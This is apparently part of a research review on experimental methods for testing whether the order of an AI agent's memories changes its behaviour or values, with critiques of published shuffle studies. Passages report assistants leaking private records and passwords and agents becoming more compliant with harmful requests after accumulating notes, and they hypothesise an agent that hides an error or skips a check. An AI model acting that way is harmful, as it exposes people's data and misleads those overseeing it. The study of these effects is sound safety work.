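| 40 | −0.9 | −1.5 to −0.3 | −1.6 to −0.2 | Different, but too little to matter |
| 3 | −0.4 | −3.9 to +3.1 | −5.6 to +4.8 | Undetermined |

The experiments with 12 and 3 histories both found an average difference of −0.4, which was not significant in either. Only the 12-history experiment supports the claim that order made no important difference.

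The number of histories needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, if the true effect is zero, is approximately

N = [(1.645 + 1.282) × standard deviation of D / margin]².

For a margin of 2 points and a standard deviation of 2.09, this gives 10 histories, and slightly more with a t-test. Halving the margin to 1 point raises the number to 38. The calculation uses 1.282 instead of the earlier 0.84 because the estimate can miss the margin on either side. Singh's formula uses 0.84 here, so its sample sizes give about 60% power when the true difference is zero, instead of the intended 80%.

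Choosing the margin requires a judgement about how large a difference matters. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, advises researchers to justify the margin on practical grounds before seeing the data. Without such grounds, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the study has the power to detect. That is a weak standard for a safety question, because a small study would have a wide margin, which could make equivalence easy to declare. The positive control is a better reference. If adding the memory of the lost contract moves the average by 8 points, equivalence within a margin of 2 would mean that the original order matters less than a quarter as much as that one memory.

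An experimenter who didn't set a margin can report the smallest range centered on zero that contains the 90% interval, as Kaplan does. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such ranges exclusion bounds, because they show which effects the data rule out but don't establish that the remaining effects are negligible. For the experiment with three histories, the bound would be ±3.9 points.

Equivalence of the average scores isn't sufficient to claim that the original order changed no more than shuffling predicts. Path dependence could make the agent more honest in some histories and less honest in others, with an average near zero. The experimenter should therefore also calculate, for each history,

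extra disagreement = disagreement between the original and the shuffles − disagreement between pairs of shuffles.

Only the upper limit matters here, so the top of the 90% interval has to be below the margin. A complete result might read: "Over 12 histories, the original order scored 0.4 points below the average of five shuffles (90% interval −1.5 to +0.7; margin ±2, set before the experiment). Answers differed between the original order and the shuffles 14% of the time, and between one shuffle and another 13% of the time (difference 1 point, 90% interval −1 to +3; margin 4)." If the second interval had extended to +5, the experimenter could claim equivalence for the average score but not for the individual answers.

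## Telling position effects from path dependence

Suppose an agent answers value probes differently after its original history than after shuffled ones, and a permutation test makes chance an unlikely explanation. The cause is still unclear because the two arms usually differ in two ways. The agent received the memories in a different order, which can cause path dependence, and the test prompt lists them in a different order, which can cause a position effect.

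### Crossing arrival order with display order

The experimenter can separate position effects from path dependence by varying the display order and the build order independently. They build one store in the original arrival order and another in a shuffled order, then display each store in both orders, which gives four conditions.

Suppose the office agent writes one note after each event. Both stores then contain a note about every event, so the notes in either store can be shown in either order. The table gives invented average ratings on the honesty probes.

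| | Displayed in original order | Displayed in shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Store built in original order | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Store built in shuffled order | 3.8 | 3.7 |

The display effect is the average difference between the columns:

[(4.2 − 3.9) + (3.8 − 3.7)] / 2 = 0.2.

The arrival effect is the average difference between the rows:

[(4.2 − 3.8) + (3.9 − 3.7)] / 2 = 0.3.

The interaction is how much the display effect differs between the two stores:

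(4.2 − 3.9) − (3.8 − 3.7) = 0.2.

An ordinary experiment compares only the top left cell with the bottom right one and finds a difference of 0.5 points. That difference always equals the display effect plus the arrival effect, so 0.3 points of it is path dependence. The interaction cancels out of the sum, so an experiment with only those two cells can't detect it. In this example, display order matters more for the store built in the original order. One possible reason is that the notes refer back to one another ("the client complained again") and make most sense in the order the agent wrote them.

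If the four averages have independent errors of equal size, the display and arrival effects each have the same standard error as a single cell. The interaction's standard error is twice as large, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many runs. But the errors are often not independent, because both cells in a row use the same store. One harshly worded note can lower both ratings, which cancels out of the display effect but not the arrival effect. The experimenter should therefore build several stores in each arrival order, and use several shuffled orders in case one of them is unusual.

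Xu and colleagues ran a crossed experiment on their MemoChat-style memory system. For each of 63 questions, they displayed two stores, built in opposite arrival orders, in both the system's own layout and a reversed one. They collected two answers per question for each combination of store and layout, 504 in total. The table shows the order excess in percentage points.

| What differed | Order excess | 95% interval |
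|---|---|---|
| Display order | 1.3 | −1.0 to 4.0 |
| Arrival order, own layout | 8.9 | 0.8 to 19.5 |
| Arrival order, reversed layout | 2.9 | 0.0 to 7.2 |
| Arrival order, average of both layouts | 5.9 | 1.6 to 11.2 |

The arrival effect exceeded the display effect by 4.6 points (0.4 to 10.1). The arrival effect also looks larger in the system's own layout, but the intervals are too wide to confirm an interaction. Random wording can't explain the arrival effect, because this version of MemoChat writes its summaries with a fixed program, not a language model. When the team rebuilt the stores, 125 of 126 contexts came out exactly the same.

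The display effect may be larger than it appears in the table. Reversing the layout added little disagreement but raised accuracy by 4.2 points (0.4 to 8.0). The reversal was also mild. Each prompt contained four summaries, four retrieved conversations and two recent ones, and the team reversed the order only within each group, so no summary moved past a conversation.

### When the stores hold different text

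In the MemoChat experiment, the model received the same number of text blocks from each store, but for every question some of the text differed between the stores. Many memory systems would have the same problem. If one store has merged the impatient manager and the lying colleague into a single note about a bad week, and the other has kept them separate, the two sets of notes can't be put in the same order.

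The experimenter can then fix an ordering rule instead of a list, such as sorting the entries in both stores by the date of the earliest event each entry covers. This requires a record of which events went into which entry. A summary that covers events 3 and 30 could reasonably go in either place, so the test is worth running with both placements. Padding the shorter prompt keeps the probe at the same distance from the start in both arms.

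When the two stores contain different text, the arrival effect includes a difference in content, but it still counts as path dependence. The experimenter can test whether one missing record explains the effect by putting that record back, as in the restoration test described earlier.

### Averaging over display orders

If no rule gives comparable layouts, the experimenter can display each store in many random orders and average the ratings. Averaging should remove a gap between the two stores caused by position, since every memory appears in every part of the prompt, but leave a gap caused by path dependence.

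Suppose ratings from one store have a standard deviation of 0.3 across display orders. With 20 random orders per store, the difference between the two stores' average ratings has a standard error of 0.3 × √(2/20), or about 0.09. An arrival effect of 0.3 would be clear. If the entries in the two stores correspond, using the same 20 orders for both should cancel some of this noise.

Testing every order is possible only for very short lists. Egressy and Stühmer (*Set-LLM*, 2025) took a majority vote over all orders of the options in multiple-choice questions, except that for questions with five options they tried only 24 of the 120 orders. Forty memories have about 8 × 10⁴⁷ orders. Rotating the list 40 times puts each memory in each slot exactly once, but it leaves almost every memory next to its original neighbours. Random orders are therefore a better choice if the agent's memories refer to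 one another.

### Moving one memory through the slots

Averaging removes position effects without explaining them. To find out whether position accounts for the gap, the experimenter can move an important memory through several slots in one store and ask the probe question each time. Moving a memory from slot 1 to slot 20 also shifts 19 other memories, so swapping it with a routine note of the same length is cleaner.

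For several important memories, the results give a simple model of the rating:

predicted rating = base + Σ wᵢ × c(slot of memory i).

Here wᵢ is the full effect of memory i, and c is the share of that effect that remains at a given slot. The model assumes that the effects of different memories add up and that one curve fits them all. To check these assumptions, the experimenter can first use the model to predict ratings for a few new display orders of the same store. If those predictions fail, the curve can't be used to tell position effects from path dependence.

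Suppose the memory of the lost contract is in slot 1 in the original arm and slot 20 in the shuffled arm, and the ratings differ by 0.6. If moving the memory between those slots within the original store lowers the rating by 0.5, position explains most of the gap. If the move changes the rating by only 0.1, position explains little of it. The unexplained part of the gap should be near zero if position is the only cause, and larger than the noise if there is path dependence.

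### Adding neutral material

A third test adds the same neutral text, such as a series of routine deliveries, between the memories and the probe in both arms. The gap should shrink if it comes from the memories closest to the probe, and mostly remain if the stores themselves differ. Putting the text before the memories tests for an advantage at the start of the prompt. Both versions lengthen the prompt, which can change the position curve, so the experimenter should try several lengths of added text.

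*Old Habits Die Hard* gives some idea of how much text is enough. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) measured how strongly a model's earlier behaviour in a conversation carries forward, by comparing

Δₖ = P(behaviour now | it occurred in each of the last k turns) − P(behaviour now | it occurred in the last k − 1 turns but not in the one before them).

The effect was strongest for the most recent turn. It dropped sharply for the second and third turns back but was still measurable, so one neutral turn before the probe would not be enough to remove it.

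Neutral text can change the answers. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether changing an agent's self-description has lasting effects. In the first experiment, the agent accumulated memories under a description that favoured quick, decisive answers. After Tallam restored the original description, 68% of the shift toward decisive answers remained. Tallam then ran a pilot on two other models with ten tasks, using memories that consisted of 50 short technical questions and answers, written in advance and unrelated to the tasks. After the original description was restored, the answers were still about as far from the control answers as they had been with only the edited description.

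The edit can't have influenced those 50 items, so the remaining distance in the pilot is not a trace of the agent's history. The added text explains it better. One of the models wrote an average of 1,580 characters in the control arm and 575 after the restoration, perhaps because it copied the short style of the items. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't separate a trace in memory from a general effect of changing the prompt. An arm whose memory has the same length and style but a different history would be a better comparison than an arm with an empty memory, whose prompt would be identical to the control's.

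Meaningless filler can affect the size of an order effect. Xu and colleagues padded their prompts with either "one" or "x" so that the evidence and the question started at the same point in both prompts of each pair. With the policy that keeps the three latest records, the order excess was 49 points with "one" and 38 with "x". Some of that difference may be noise, but experimenters should use more than one neutral filler.

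### Swapping stores between agents

In a store swap, the agent with the original history and the agent with the shuffled history exchange memory stores and keep everything else. If the difference in ratings is due to display settings, it stays with the agents. If it is in the stores, it moves with them. The share that moves is

(recipient after the swap − recipient before) / (donor before − recipient before).

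If the original agent scores 4.2, the shuffled agent scores 3.7, and giving the shuffled agent the original store raises its score to 4.0, the swap closes 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% of the gap. The rest could come from display settings or from something else the agent has changed, such as a self-description or a task list. If the agents differ only in their stores and layouts, the swap adds nothing to the crossed design.

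Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, swapped memories between agents that had been talking freely on three simulated social platforms. Each of the 50 agents had a fixed personality description and wrote its own memories. Across 20 pairs, agents given another agent's memories moved about 60% of the way toward the donor's measured behaviour. Swapping the personality descriptions instead moved them almost as far. The two effects add up to more than 100%, perhaps because an agent's memories also reflect its personality. The result shows that memories can carry behaviour from one agent to another, but it doesn't show that their order matters, because the agents had different experiences.

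Simply replacing a memory could also disturb an agent. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) controls for this in robot tests. The robots still succeeded in 95 of 96 trials when the experimenters rebuilt each robot's own history and put it back, but they went for the wrong target when given a history of the opposite task. For one type of robot, readings taken soon after the replacement were ambiguous, although its later actions followed the new history. A value probe right after a swap could similarly miss an effect that appears later in the agent's behavior.

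Swapping the model that reads the memory stores can also help find the source of a difference. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026), two models each built memory stores, and both then read every store. If two models both give lower ratings with the shuffled store, the difference probably comes from the store's text. If only the original model does, the result depends on how that model reads the notes.

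### Shuffling in blocks

Block shuffles let an experimenter compare the effect of moving memories with the effect of separating them from their neighbours. The experimenter divides the history into blocks and shuffles the blocks, keeping the order inside each one. The table shows what happens to 40 memories on average.

| Block size | Average distance moved | Neighbouring pairs kept together inside blocks |
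|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 slots | 0 of 39 |
| 5 | 13.1 slots | 32 of 39 |
| 10 | 12.5 slots | 36 of 39 |
| 20 | 10.0 slots | 38 of 39 |

When memories are shuffled in blocks of up to ten, they move about as far as in a full shuffle, so an effect that depends only on position should hardly change with block size. Path dependence that comes from one event influencing the next should be much weaker with blocks of five than with single memories. If a slow build-up over many events matters, the effect should remain until the blocks are very large.

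Shuffling only within blocks of five moves memories by just 1.6 slots on average, but many neighbours change places. This should have almost no effect if order matters only through a smooth position curve, but a clear effect if there is path dependence between neighbouring events.

Neighbouring memories can also affect each other inside the prompt, through attention. The experimenter should therefore shuffle the arrival order in blocks and keep the display order fixed. Otherwise, a short-range effect could come from either the arrival order or attention between neighbouring memories.

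### Calibrating on exchangeable memories

The experimenter can also run the whole procedure on memories whose order carries no information, such as 40 unrelated deliveries and client messages. These memories should match the real ones in number, length and influence on the ratings, because less influential memories are likely to produce a smaller order effect anyway.

If the model has a general position effect, the display effect should be similar for the real and exchangeable memories. If path dependence comes from the meaning of the sequence, the arrival effect should be larger for the real memories. The exchangeable set can also show an arrival effect, because a store that drops old records drops them whatever they contain. If the arrival effect is 0.3 for the real memories and 0.25 for the exchangeable ones, most of the path dependence probably comes from how the software handles any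 set of records.

### Three routes to path dependence

An arrival effect can come about in at least three ways, and the experimenter can test for each by switching it off.

The store may drop or merge different records depending on the order in which they arrive. To test for this, the experimenter can rebuild both stores with software that keeps every record separately. If the effect of arrival order disappears, the cause was lost or merged records. Xu and colleagues checked every possible order of each user's records and found that about 80% of orders changed which records their compacting policy kept.

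**Earlier notes influence later ones.** An agent that has just recorded a colleague's lie may describe a late invoice as suspicious. To test this, the experimenter has the agent write each note with an empty memory and then builds both stores from those notes. If both stores had kept all the notes before and the arrival effect now disappears, the influence between notes caused it. Measuring the noise floor again takes several sets of notes per order.

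An agent's earlier choices change its later experiences. If it hides an error on Monday, it may face an angry client on Tuesday. Only a task shuffle can detect this effect. The experimenter runs the shuffle once with the agent's choices affecting later events, and once with a script that fixes those events whatever the agent does. If the script removes the difference between orders, the agent's choices caused that difference. A more targeted test copies the agent just before one decision, makes the two copies decide differently and lets both continue.

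An experimenter can switch off the routes one at a time. Suppose two task orders differ by 0.5 points when the agent's choices can affect later events, 0.3 when events are scripted, and 0.1 when the agent also writes each note separately. Keeping every record then brings the difference to zero. In this invented case, choices account for 0.2 points, influence between notes for 0.2 and lost records for 0.1. These shares could differ if the experimenter switched the routes off in another sequence, because the routes can reinforce one another. The final zero is a check on the procedure, because with the same events, separately written notes, complete stores and a fixed layout, the prompts should be the same apart from random differences in wording and in the agent's decisions.

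### Models that ignore order

Another option is to have an order-invariant model read both stores. Its answers can't depend on the order of the memories, so any difference between its answers for the two stores must come from their text.

Egressy and Stühmer built such a model, Set-LLM, by adapting existing language models. All items in a set start from the same position number, and the model can't attend from one item to another. They also removed the causal mask from the prompt, so nothing marks one item as earlier. The position and attention changes are both necessary. With only the position signals removed, Gemma 2B's accuracy on one set of science questions still fell from 36% on average to 15% with the least favourable order of the options.

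Set-LLM gave the same answer in every order and was usually slightly more accurate than the ordinary model. But it requires access to the model's weights and further training, which took one to four hours per test on a single high-end chip. It also has to run in 32-bit precision, because rounding could otherwise bring back small order effects. Egressy and Stühmer tested it only on multiple-choice questions, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Set-LLM also blocks attention between memories, which is a drawback when they make sense only together. The two-pass design by Fang and colleagues avoids this, but it turns 4,000 tokens of memories into 8,000.

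A critic can object that this is no longer the same model. Its values may differ from the agent's, and it may react less to memories in general. PINE, the method in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024), partly addresses this objection because it works on existing Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5 models without retraining, but the model then processes the prompt in a way it did not learn in training.

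An arrival effect that persists in an order-invariant model is good evidence that the stores differ in a way that matters, but its disappearance is less informative, because the new model may just be less sensitive to the memories' content. The experimenter can check this by adding the memory of the lost contract and seeing whether the rating still changes. Averaging over display orders is usually the better first choice, because it keeps the agent's own model. In either case, the notes may contain dates, which an order-invariant model can still read.

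### Whether a position effect is an artefact

All these tests treat position effects as something to remove. One objection is that in a working agent the newest memories often do come last. If the agent becomes less honest whenever its latest memory is a complaint about its speed, its users face that behaviour, whatever causes it. An average over 20 random layouts would not describe the agent they use.

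Tests of working agents give this objection some support. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PATH-Bench*, gave eight agents a block of five tasks expected to help with a test task and another block expected to interfere with it. Seven of the eight agents improved again when the helpful block came second, and five lost part of their earlier gain when the interfering block came second. The agents' performance depended more on recent experience than on their history as a whole. The experiment does not separate the possible causes, which include what the agents stored, what they retrieved and where the retrieved material appeared in the prompt.

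Whether a position effect counts as an artefact depends on the claim. If the claim is about risk in use, the experimenter should display each history exactly as the deployed software would, and the relevant figure is the full difference of 0.5 in the invented example. Calling the position effect an artefact would then hide a real risk. If the claim is that the agent's experiences have lastingly changed it, only the arrival effect of 0.3 is relevant, because altered notes keep the store different, while a purely positional effect ends when new memories push the complaint away from the end of the prompt or a developer changes the layout.

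Showing that a change lasts also requires following the agent over time. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (Subaharan, 2026) measured hysteresis, the area between an agent's path into a bad mood and its path back. Software outside the model tracked the mood and described it in the prompt. Hysteresis was zero by definition for the agent without a stored mood and rose from 4.36 to 21.19 as the software's rules made the mood slower to change. This is weak evidence about agents in general, because the rules imposed the slowness and the study used one small model with five runs per condition. Even the version whose stored mood simply copied the latest signal scored 4.36, and part of the area may come from content, because the conversation was hostile on the way down and friendly on the way back. A fairer test would give two agents the same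 events in different orders, then the same long series of new events, and check whether their ratings converge.

A position effect can also turn into path dependence over time. Suppose a complaint about speed comes last in the prompt, so the agent skips a check and records that it did. A week later, the complaint has moved to the middle, but the record of the skipped check is still in the store and may make the agent more likely to skip another. A single test with a frozen store can't detect this, so testing a claim about long-term risk also requires shuffling the tasks while keeping the deployed layout.

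### From results to conclusions

A "yes" in the table means that the effect is larger than the noise, and a "no" means that its interval lies within a margin set in advance. If an interval is too wide to support either answer, the cause remains undetermined.

| Display effect | Arrival effect | Further result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No interaction, and the original difference does not return in new runs | Probably a chance result |
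| Yes | No | Averaging over display orders removes the gap, and moving the important memories reproduces it | Position effect: a possible risk in use, but no evidence of lasting change |
| No | Yes | Keeping every record removes the gap | Path dependence through lost or merged records |
| No | Yes | The gap remains with every record kept but disappears when the agent writes each note separately | Path dependence through the influence of earlier notes |
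| Yes | Yes | Averaging over display orders reduces the gap but does not remove it | Both causes, with a separate estimate for each |
| No | No | Clear interaction | The effect of display order depends on the store, so the four cells need separate reporting |
| Yes or no | Yes | Exchangeable memories give an arrival effect of the same size | Path dependence from how the software handles any records, with no sign that the meaning of the sequence matters |
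| Yes or no | No, with finished records | A task shuffle gives a gap in a fixed layout, and scripted events remove it | Path dependence through the agent's earlier choices |

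## Published experiments that shuffled an agent's history

Only a few experiments have changed the order of an agent's history and then tested the agent. They use such different methods that their headline results are hard to compare, but the same eight questions help in judging each one:

1. What did the experimenters reorder: the display of the records, their arrival, the tasks or the dates?
2. Had both arms received the same items by the time of each probe?
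3. Could the order carry information, for example because one message corrects another?
4. How many orders did they test, and did they draw them at random?
5. How often did they repeat a single order, starting from the step that the shuffle changes?
6. Does the outcome measure values, and how often is the scoring wrong?
7. Do they report how many individual answers changed, or only an average?
8. Would the same pattern appear if order had no effect?

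### Office assistants with shuffled messages

Al-Tawaha and colleagues used three streams of messages: about 4,000 invented ones from a medical practice, about 4,000 from a university registrar, and real mailboxes from the energy company Enron. At each checkpoint they froze the memory and gave the assistant every request twice, once with memory and once without. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if an AI judge called the reply with memory unsafe, the reply without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched a retrieved record.

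The no-memory comparison is a strength. In one Enron mailbox, violations accumulated even for an assistant without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

On the two invented streams, the violation rate rose to about 0.3–0.5 for memory designs that search broadly through the history, but stayed at about 0.1–0.2 for short-term memory. Several designs still showed the rise after full shuffling, though MemTree's rate dropped substantially. Shuffling in blocks of 50 messages largely preserved the rise.

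This is an arrival shuffle. The messages are scripted, so a bad reply on Monday can't cause an angry message on Tuesday. Judging by the team's descriptions, the shuffle did something different in each of the eight designs.

| Memory design | What the model receives | What a shuffle can change |
|---|---|---|
| Full memory | Every record, in storage order | Display order |
| Short-term memory | The latest few records | Which records appear |
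| Long-term memory | The records most similar to the request | Almost nothing |
| Generative Agents | Records ranked by recency, importance and similarity, plus some reflections | The ranking and the reflections |
| MemoryBank | Summaries of blocks of time | Which records share a summary |
| Self-Controlled Memory | Similar records and their summaries, with some weight on recency | The ranking |
| MemGPT | Recent records, archived records and a running summary | Which records stay in full, and the summary |
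| MemTree | Records and summaries found by searching a tree | Which records the tree merges |

Long-term memory could serve as a built-in control. It keeps every record and ranks them only by similarity, so the same messages should produce the same prompt whatever order they arrive in. Any gap between its original and shuffled curves is therefore an estimate of run-to-run noise.

That holds only if both arms contain the same messages at each checkpoint. The team's wording suggests that they shuffled within each prefix: the first 200 messages, then the first 400, and so on. If they instead shuffled all 4,000 messages and then took the first 200, those would include only about 5% of the original first 200, and the two arms would have the same messages only at the last checkpoint.

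### Whether content outweighs order

Al-Tawaha and colleagues conclude that accumulated content is the main cause of the rise and that order is secondary. They don't report how many shuffles they ran at each level or any repeats of a single order. The bands on their charts show variation between requests, not between orders, so it is safest to treat each shuffled curve as a single random draw from the possible orders.

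With 40 requests and a violation rate of 0.3, the standard error is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 40) = 0.072,

or about 7 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 14 points. Both orders used the same requests, so the error in the difference between them depends on how many requests changed outcome. If 8 of 40 did, it is again about 7 points. A true order effect of 10 points could easily go unnoticed at a single checkpoint.

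The team points out that its rates apply only to the chosen requests. Interpreted this way, the rates have no sampling error from the choice of requests, but run-to-run noise and the particular shuffle still affect them, and the experiment measured neither effect.

The first half of the conclusion is well supported. Violations rose with the amount of memory in several designs and streams, and they still rose after a full shuffle, so the rise doesn't require the original sequence. The second half is less well supported. Order clearly seemed to matter for MemTree, and the data for the other designs don't rule out effects of about 10 points. Equal violation rates could also hide individual changes that cancel out.

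Shuffling 4,000 messages in blocks of 50 keeps 98% of neighbouring messages together but moves most messages almost as far as a full shuffle does. If MemTree's rate falls only under full shuffling, the loss of local order is the likely cause, as the team suggests.

But local order carries meaning in these streams, and a full shuffle can put a reply before its question or a correction before the mistake. The team identified three main causes of violations, one of which is an outdated fact overriding a correction, so even an ideal assistant might behave differently after the shuffle.

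The choice of requests could also exaggerate the drop. One of the team's two sets consists of requests on which at least one memory design had produced a violation in a pilot. If the pilot used the original order, some of those requests were probably included by chance and would cause fewer violations in any new order. The other set, a random sample, showed the same upward trend at lower rates and would be the better choice for a shuffle.

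### An error-prone judge

A human checked 855 pairs of replies, each with one reply generated with memory and one without. The automated procedure had labelled 161 of the pairs as memory-induced violations. The human confirmed only 81 of these and found no violations that the procedure had missed. The procedure's false-positive rate was about 10% for the medical practice, 18% for the registrar and 2% for Enron.

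If those rates also apply to the 40 requests, an assistant with no memory-induced violations at all would score 10 to 18% on the invented streams. That is about the level reported for short-term memory. A measured rate of 40% at the registrar would correspond to a true rate of

(0.40 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 27%.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't depend on the amount of memory and so can't cause the upward trend. This is plausible for most of the errors but less certain for 26 of the 159 disagreements, in which the judge mistook a user's own data for a leak about somebody else. The judge can make that mistake only after the memory has retrieved a record about the user, which may happen more often as the memory fills up. A shuffle that changes what MemTree retrieves could therefore change the number of these false alarms.

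A better test of order could take less computation. Replaying each prefix separately for 20 checkpoints, three arrangements and eight designs is equivalent to replaying about 252 full histories per stream. Testing the eight designs on only the complete history, in its original order and five shuffles with three builds per order, would take 8 × 6 × 3 = 144 replays.

Even then, the experiment would measure unsafe disclosures, unauthorised promises and similar breaches. An assistant can leak a patient's record because a search returned the wrong file, even if it cares about privacy as much as before. The experiment is therefore good evidence about safety in use but only indirect evidence about values.

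### Helpful and harmful tasks in PATH-Bench

In PATH-Bench, Yang and colleagues reordered tasks instead of finished records, so what the agents did could affect what they stored. In a preliminary test, four agents worked through the same 50 tasks in two orders, with three runs per order. From one order to the other, Clin fell from first to fourth in average performance and AWM rose from second to first.

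Rankings can easily change by chance, though. If four agents were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, two rankings would disagree in 23 of 24 cases, and the top agent would fall to last place in one case in four. Real differences between agents make rankings steadier, but without rankings from repeated runs of the same order, readers can't tell how much of the change came from order. Two orders are also too few to show how much task order usually matters.

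The main experiments use helpful and harmful histories. The team first showed three language models one solved task before another and recorded whether the score on the second went up or down. A task counted as helpful or harmful to another if at least two models agreed. Eight agents then attempted a test task, worked through five related tasks, attempted the test task again, worked through five more and attempted it a third time. The team ran 30 such sequences five times each. Attempts at the test task did not update the agents' memories.

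Seven of the eight agents recovered when a helpful block followed a harmful one, and five lost part of their gain when the harmful block came second. Yang and colleagues conclude that the most recent block dominates, but a learner that ignores order completely would produce the same pattern. If a helpful block always added 10 points and a harmful one always subtracted 6, the agent's net change would go from −6 to +4 when the harmful block came first, and from +10 to +4 when it came second.

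| Sequence | First attempt | After the first block | After the second block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, then harmful | 60 | 70 | 64 |
| Harmful, then helpful | 60 | 54 | 64 |

This learner recovers in one sequence and loses part of its gain in the other, but both sequences end at 64. A lower final score when the harmful block came last would be evidence of recency. A fairer test would be to add each agent's two reported changes and compare the totals between the sequences.

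Even that comparison would mix order with content, because the team drew each block from a pool of helpful or harmful tasks, so the two sequences may contain different tasks. To isolate order, the team could keep the same five helpful and five harmful tasks, run the two blocks in both orders, and repeat each order several times.

Part of the disagreement is over the definition of "path-dependent". Yang and colleagues call performance path-dependent if it varies with the content and order of an agent's history, and their agents meet that definition. This report uses a narrower definition, in which the experiences stay the same and only their order changes. The block experiment doesn't show whether the agents are path-dependent in this narrower sense.

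It does show that the same language model can respond very differently to a history depending on its memory software. On programming tasks, four agents still improved after one harmful block, while four got worse, by as much as 14.7 points. In a separate test on multi-turn tool use, scores stayed within about five points of where they stood after a short warm-up. For much of that sequence, three agents did at least as well after mostly harmful histories as after mostly helpful ones.

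Noise also inflates the benchmark's measure of forgetting, which averages the drops below an agent's score after the warm-up and counts every rise as zero. If an agent had a constant 70% chance of solving the test task and the experimenters averaged five runs at each attempt, random variation alone would produce about 12 points of "forgetting" and an equal amount on the matching measure of gains. The reported forgetting on programming tasks is between about 5 and 18 points. Subtracting forgetting from gains removes this bias and gives the average net change.

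### A shuffle that left a third of the records in place

A shuffle may also keep some of the information it is meant to remove. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave each of six agents one passage and had them answer questions together. Two agents always received evidence, and four received irrelevant passages. After giving a first answer, each agent repeatedly chose whose answer to read, and software recorded how useful each choice had been.

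After 40 questions, the agents started 40 new ones with the correct records, with no records, or with records that the experimenters had reassigned among the agents. The last condition shuffles the names on the records without changing their order in time, and is closer to a date shuffle than to any reordering of experiences.

The experimenters moved every record about another agent to a new name but left each agent's record about itself in place. As a result, 47 of the 144 records about evidence holders (32.6%) still belonged to an evidence holder. This was predictable:

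- 24 were agents' records about themselves, which never moved.
- 24 were an evidence holder's records about the other evidence holder, which could only move to agents without evidence.
- 96 were other agents' records about an evidence holder. Each had a one-in-four chance of landing on the other evidence holder, so about 24 should have done so, and 23 did.

A completely random assignment would also leave a third of these records with evidence holders. But in this shuffle, the agents' records about themselves were all correct, while only 19% of the other records stayed with evidence holders, compared with 36% under random assignment. The shuffled agents therefore had a mixture of accurate and misleading memories rather than uninformative ones.

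Chu and colleagues describe the shuffled-record control as a partial disruption. They treated the 12 independent groups of agents as their sample, not the thousands of individual choices. With Qwen3-32B, correct records reduced the shortfall from the best available choices by 7.4% compared with shuffled records (95% interval 2.5 to 12.3). With Gemma 4 31B, the reduction was 4.7%, and the interval included zero. Correct records did not clearly improve the accuracy of either model's final answers.

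The proposed fix is to erase the agents' records about themselves in both arms and give every agent with evidence a record from an agent without it. This removes the leftover matches but makes the shuffled records even more misleading. An arm with no records is still needed to separate the benefit of correct memories from the harm of wrong ones.

Shuffles in time have a similar weakness, because a random order keeps any two memories in their original sequence half the time. Suppose the hypothesis is that the colleague's lie made the office agent suspicious of the later invoice. A single shuffle may leave the lie first and so fail to test the hypothesis. With five independent shuffles, the chance that all of them leave it first is about 3%. A block shuffle never reverses the two events if they are in the same block.

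The experimenter should therefore check which relevant pairs each shuffle reverses. Using only the orders that reverse the pair would test that hypothesis more precisely, but this test would have to be separate from the permutation test.

### The missing experiment on values

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have shuffled an agent's memories and measured its values directly. Xu and colleagues reordered memories with careful controls but asked about facts, while Geng and colleagues measured changes in stated beliefs without reordering anything.

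*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) comes closest to shuffling an agent's history. It asked language models which of two patients should receive a kidney, with earlier questions and answers still in the conversation. In a robustness test, the researchers presented the questions in a different order, which did not clearly change how the models ranked the patients' attributes or how often they were undecided.

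Some individual choices changed, almost all in cases where the patients had different numbers of dependents. Gemini 2.0 Flash also changed its preference in two cases where the patients differed in both age and drinking habits. A model's overall priorities can therefore stay stable while some of its choices between particular patients change.

The kidney questions were both the history and the test, so moving a question also changed which questions came before it, as in Kang's survey experiment. A better version would shuffle a set of dilemmas and then give every copy of the model the same new dilemma.

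Sandhan and colleagues gave models a personality test with the questions in random order, grouped by trait, or rotating through the traits. The profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo barely changed, while those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted considerably, especially when the questions were grouped. Each profile averages the answers for each trait, so individual answers may have changed even where the profile was stable. A questionnaire is also a much shorter history than weeks of work.

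Other studies measure a relevant outcome but vary the content of the history rather than its order. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) placed short stories about past conduct before a moral choice and changed one, two or three of them from neutral to good or bad. In five models, a moral choice became steadily more likely as the number of good stories increased. Experimenters could use the same materials to test order by taking one good story and two neutral ones and putting the good story first, second or last.

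Adding memories also lengthens an agent's prompt, so length alone could explain a rise in harmful behavior. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect notes from harmless tasks and then gave them harmful requests. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful browser requests without notes and 51% with them. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%, so the content of the notes mattered much more than their length.

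Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that unrelated text can also affect how coding assistants behave. They gave the assistants a risky note and up to 20,000 tokens of routine records about other work. Across seven combinations of model and software, the share of tests in which the assistant exposed a password or similar secret rose from zero to between 10 and 35%. Each combination had only 20 tests, so one test changes the share by 5 percentage points. Shuffling avoids the problem of length only if the memory software produces equally long prompts in both arms.

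Zhao and colleagues also found that harmful compliance rose early and then stayed high as agents gained experience. If the tasks always came in the same order, this could mean that the first few notes cause most of the rise, or that the most damaging tasks happened to come first. Running the tasks in several random orders would distinguish between these explanations.

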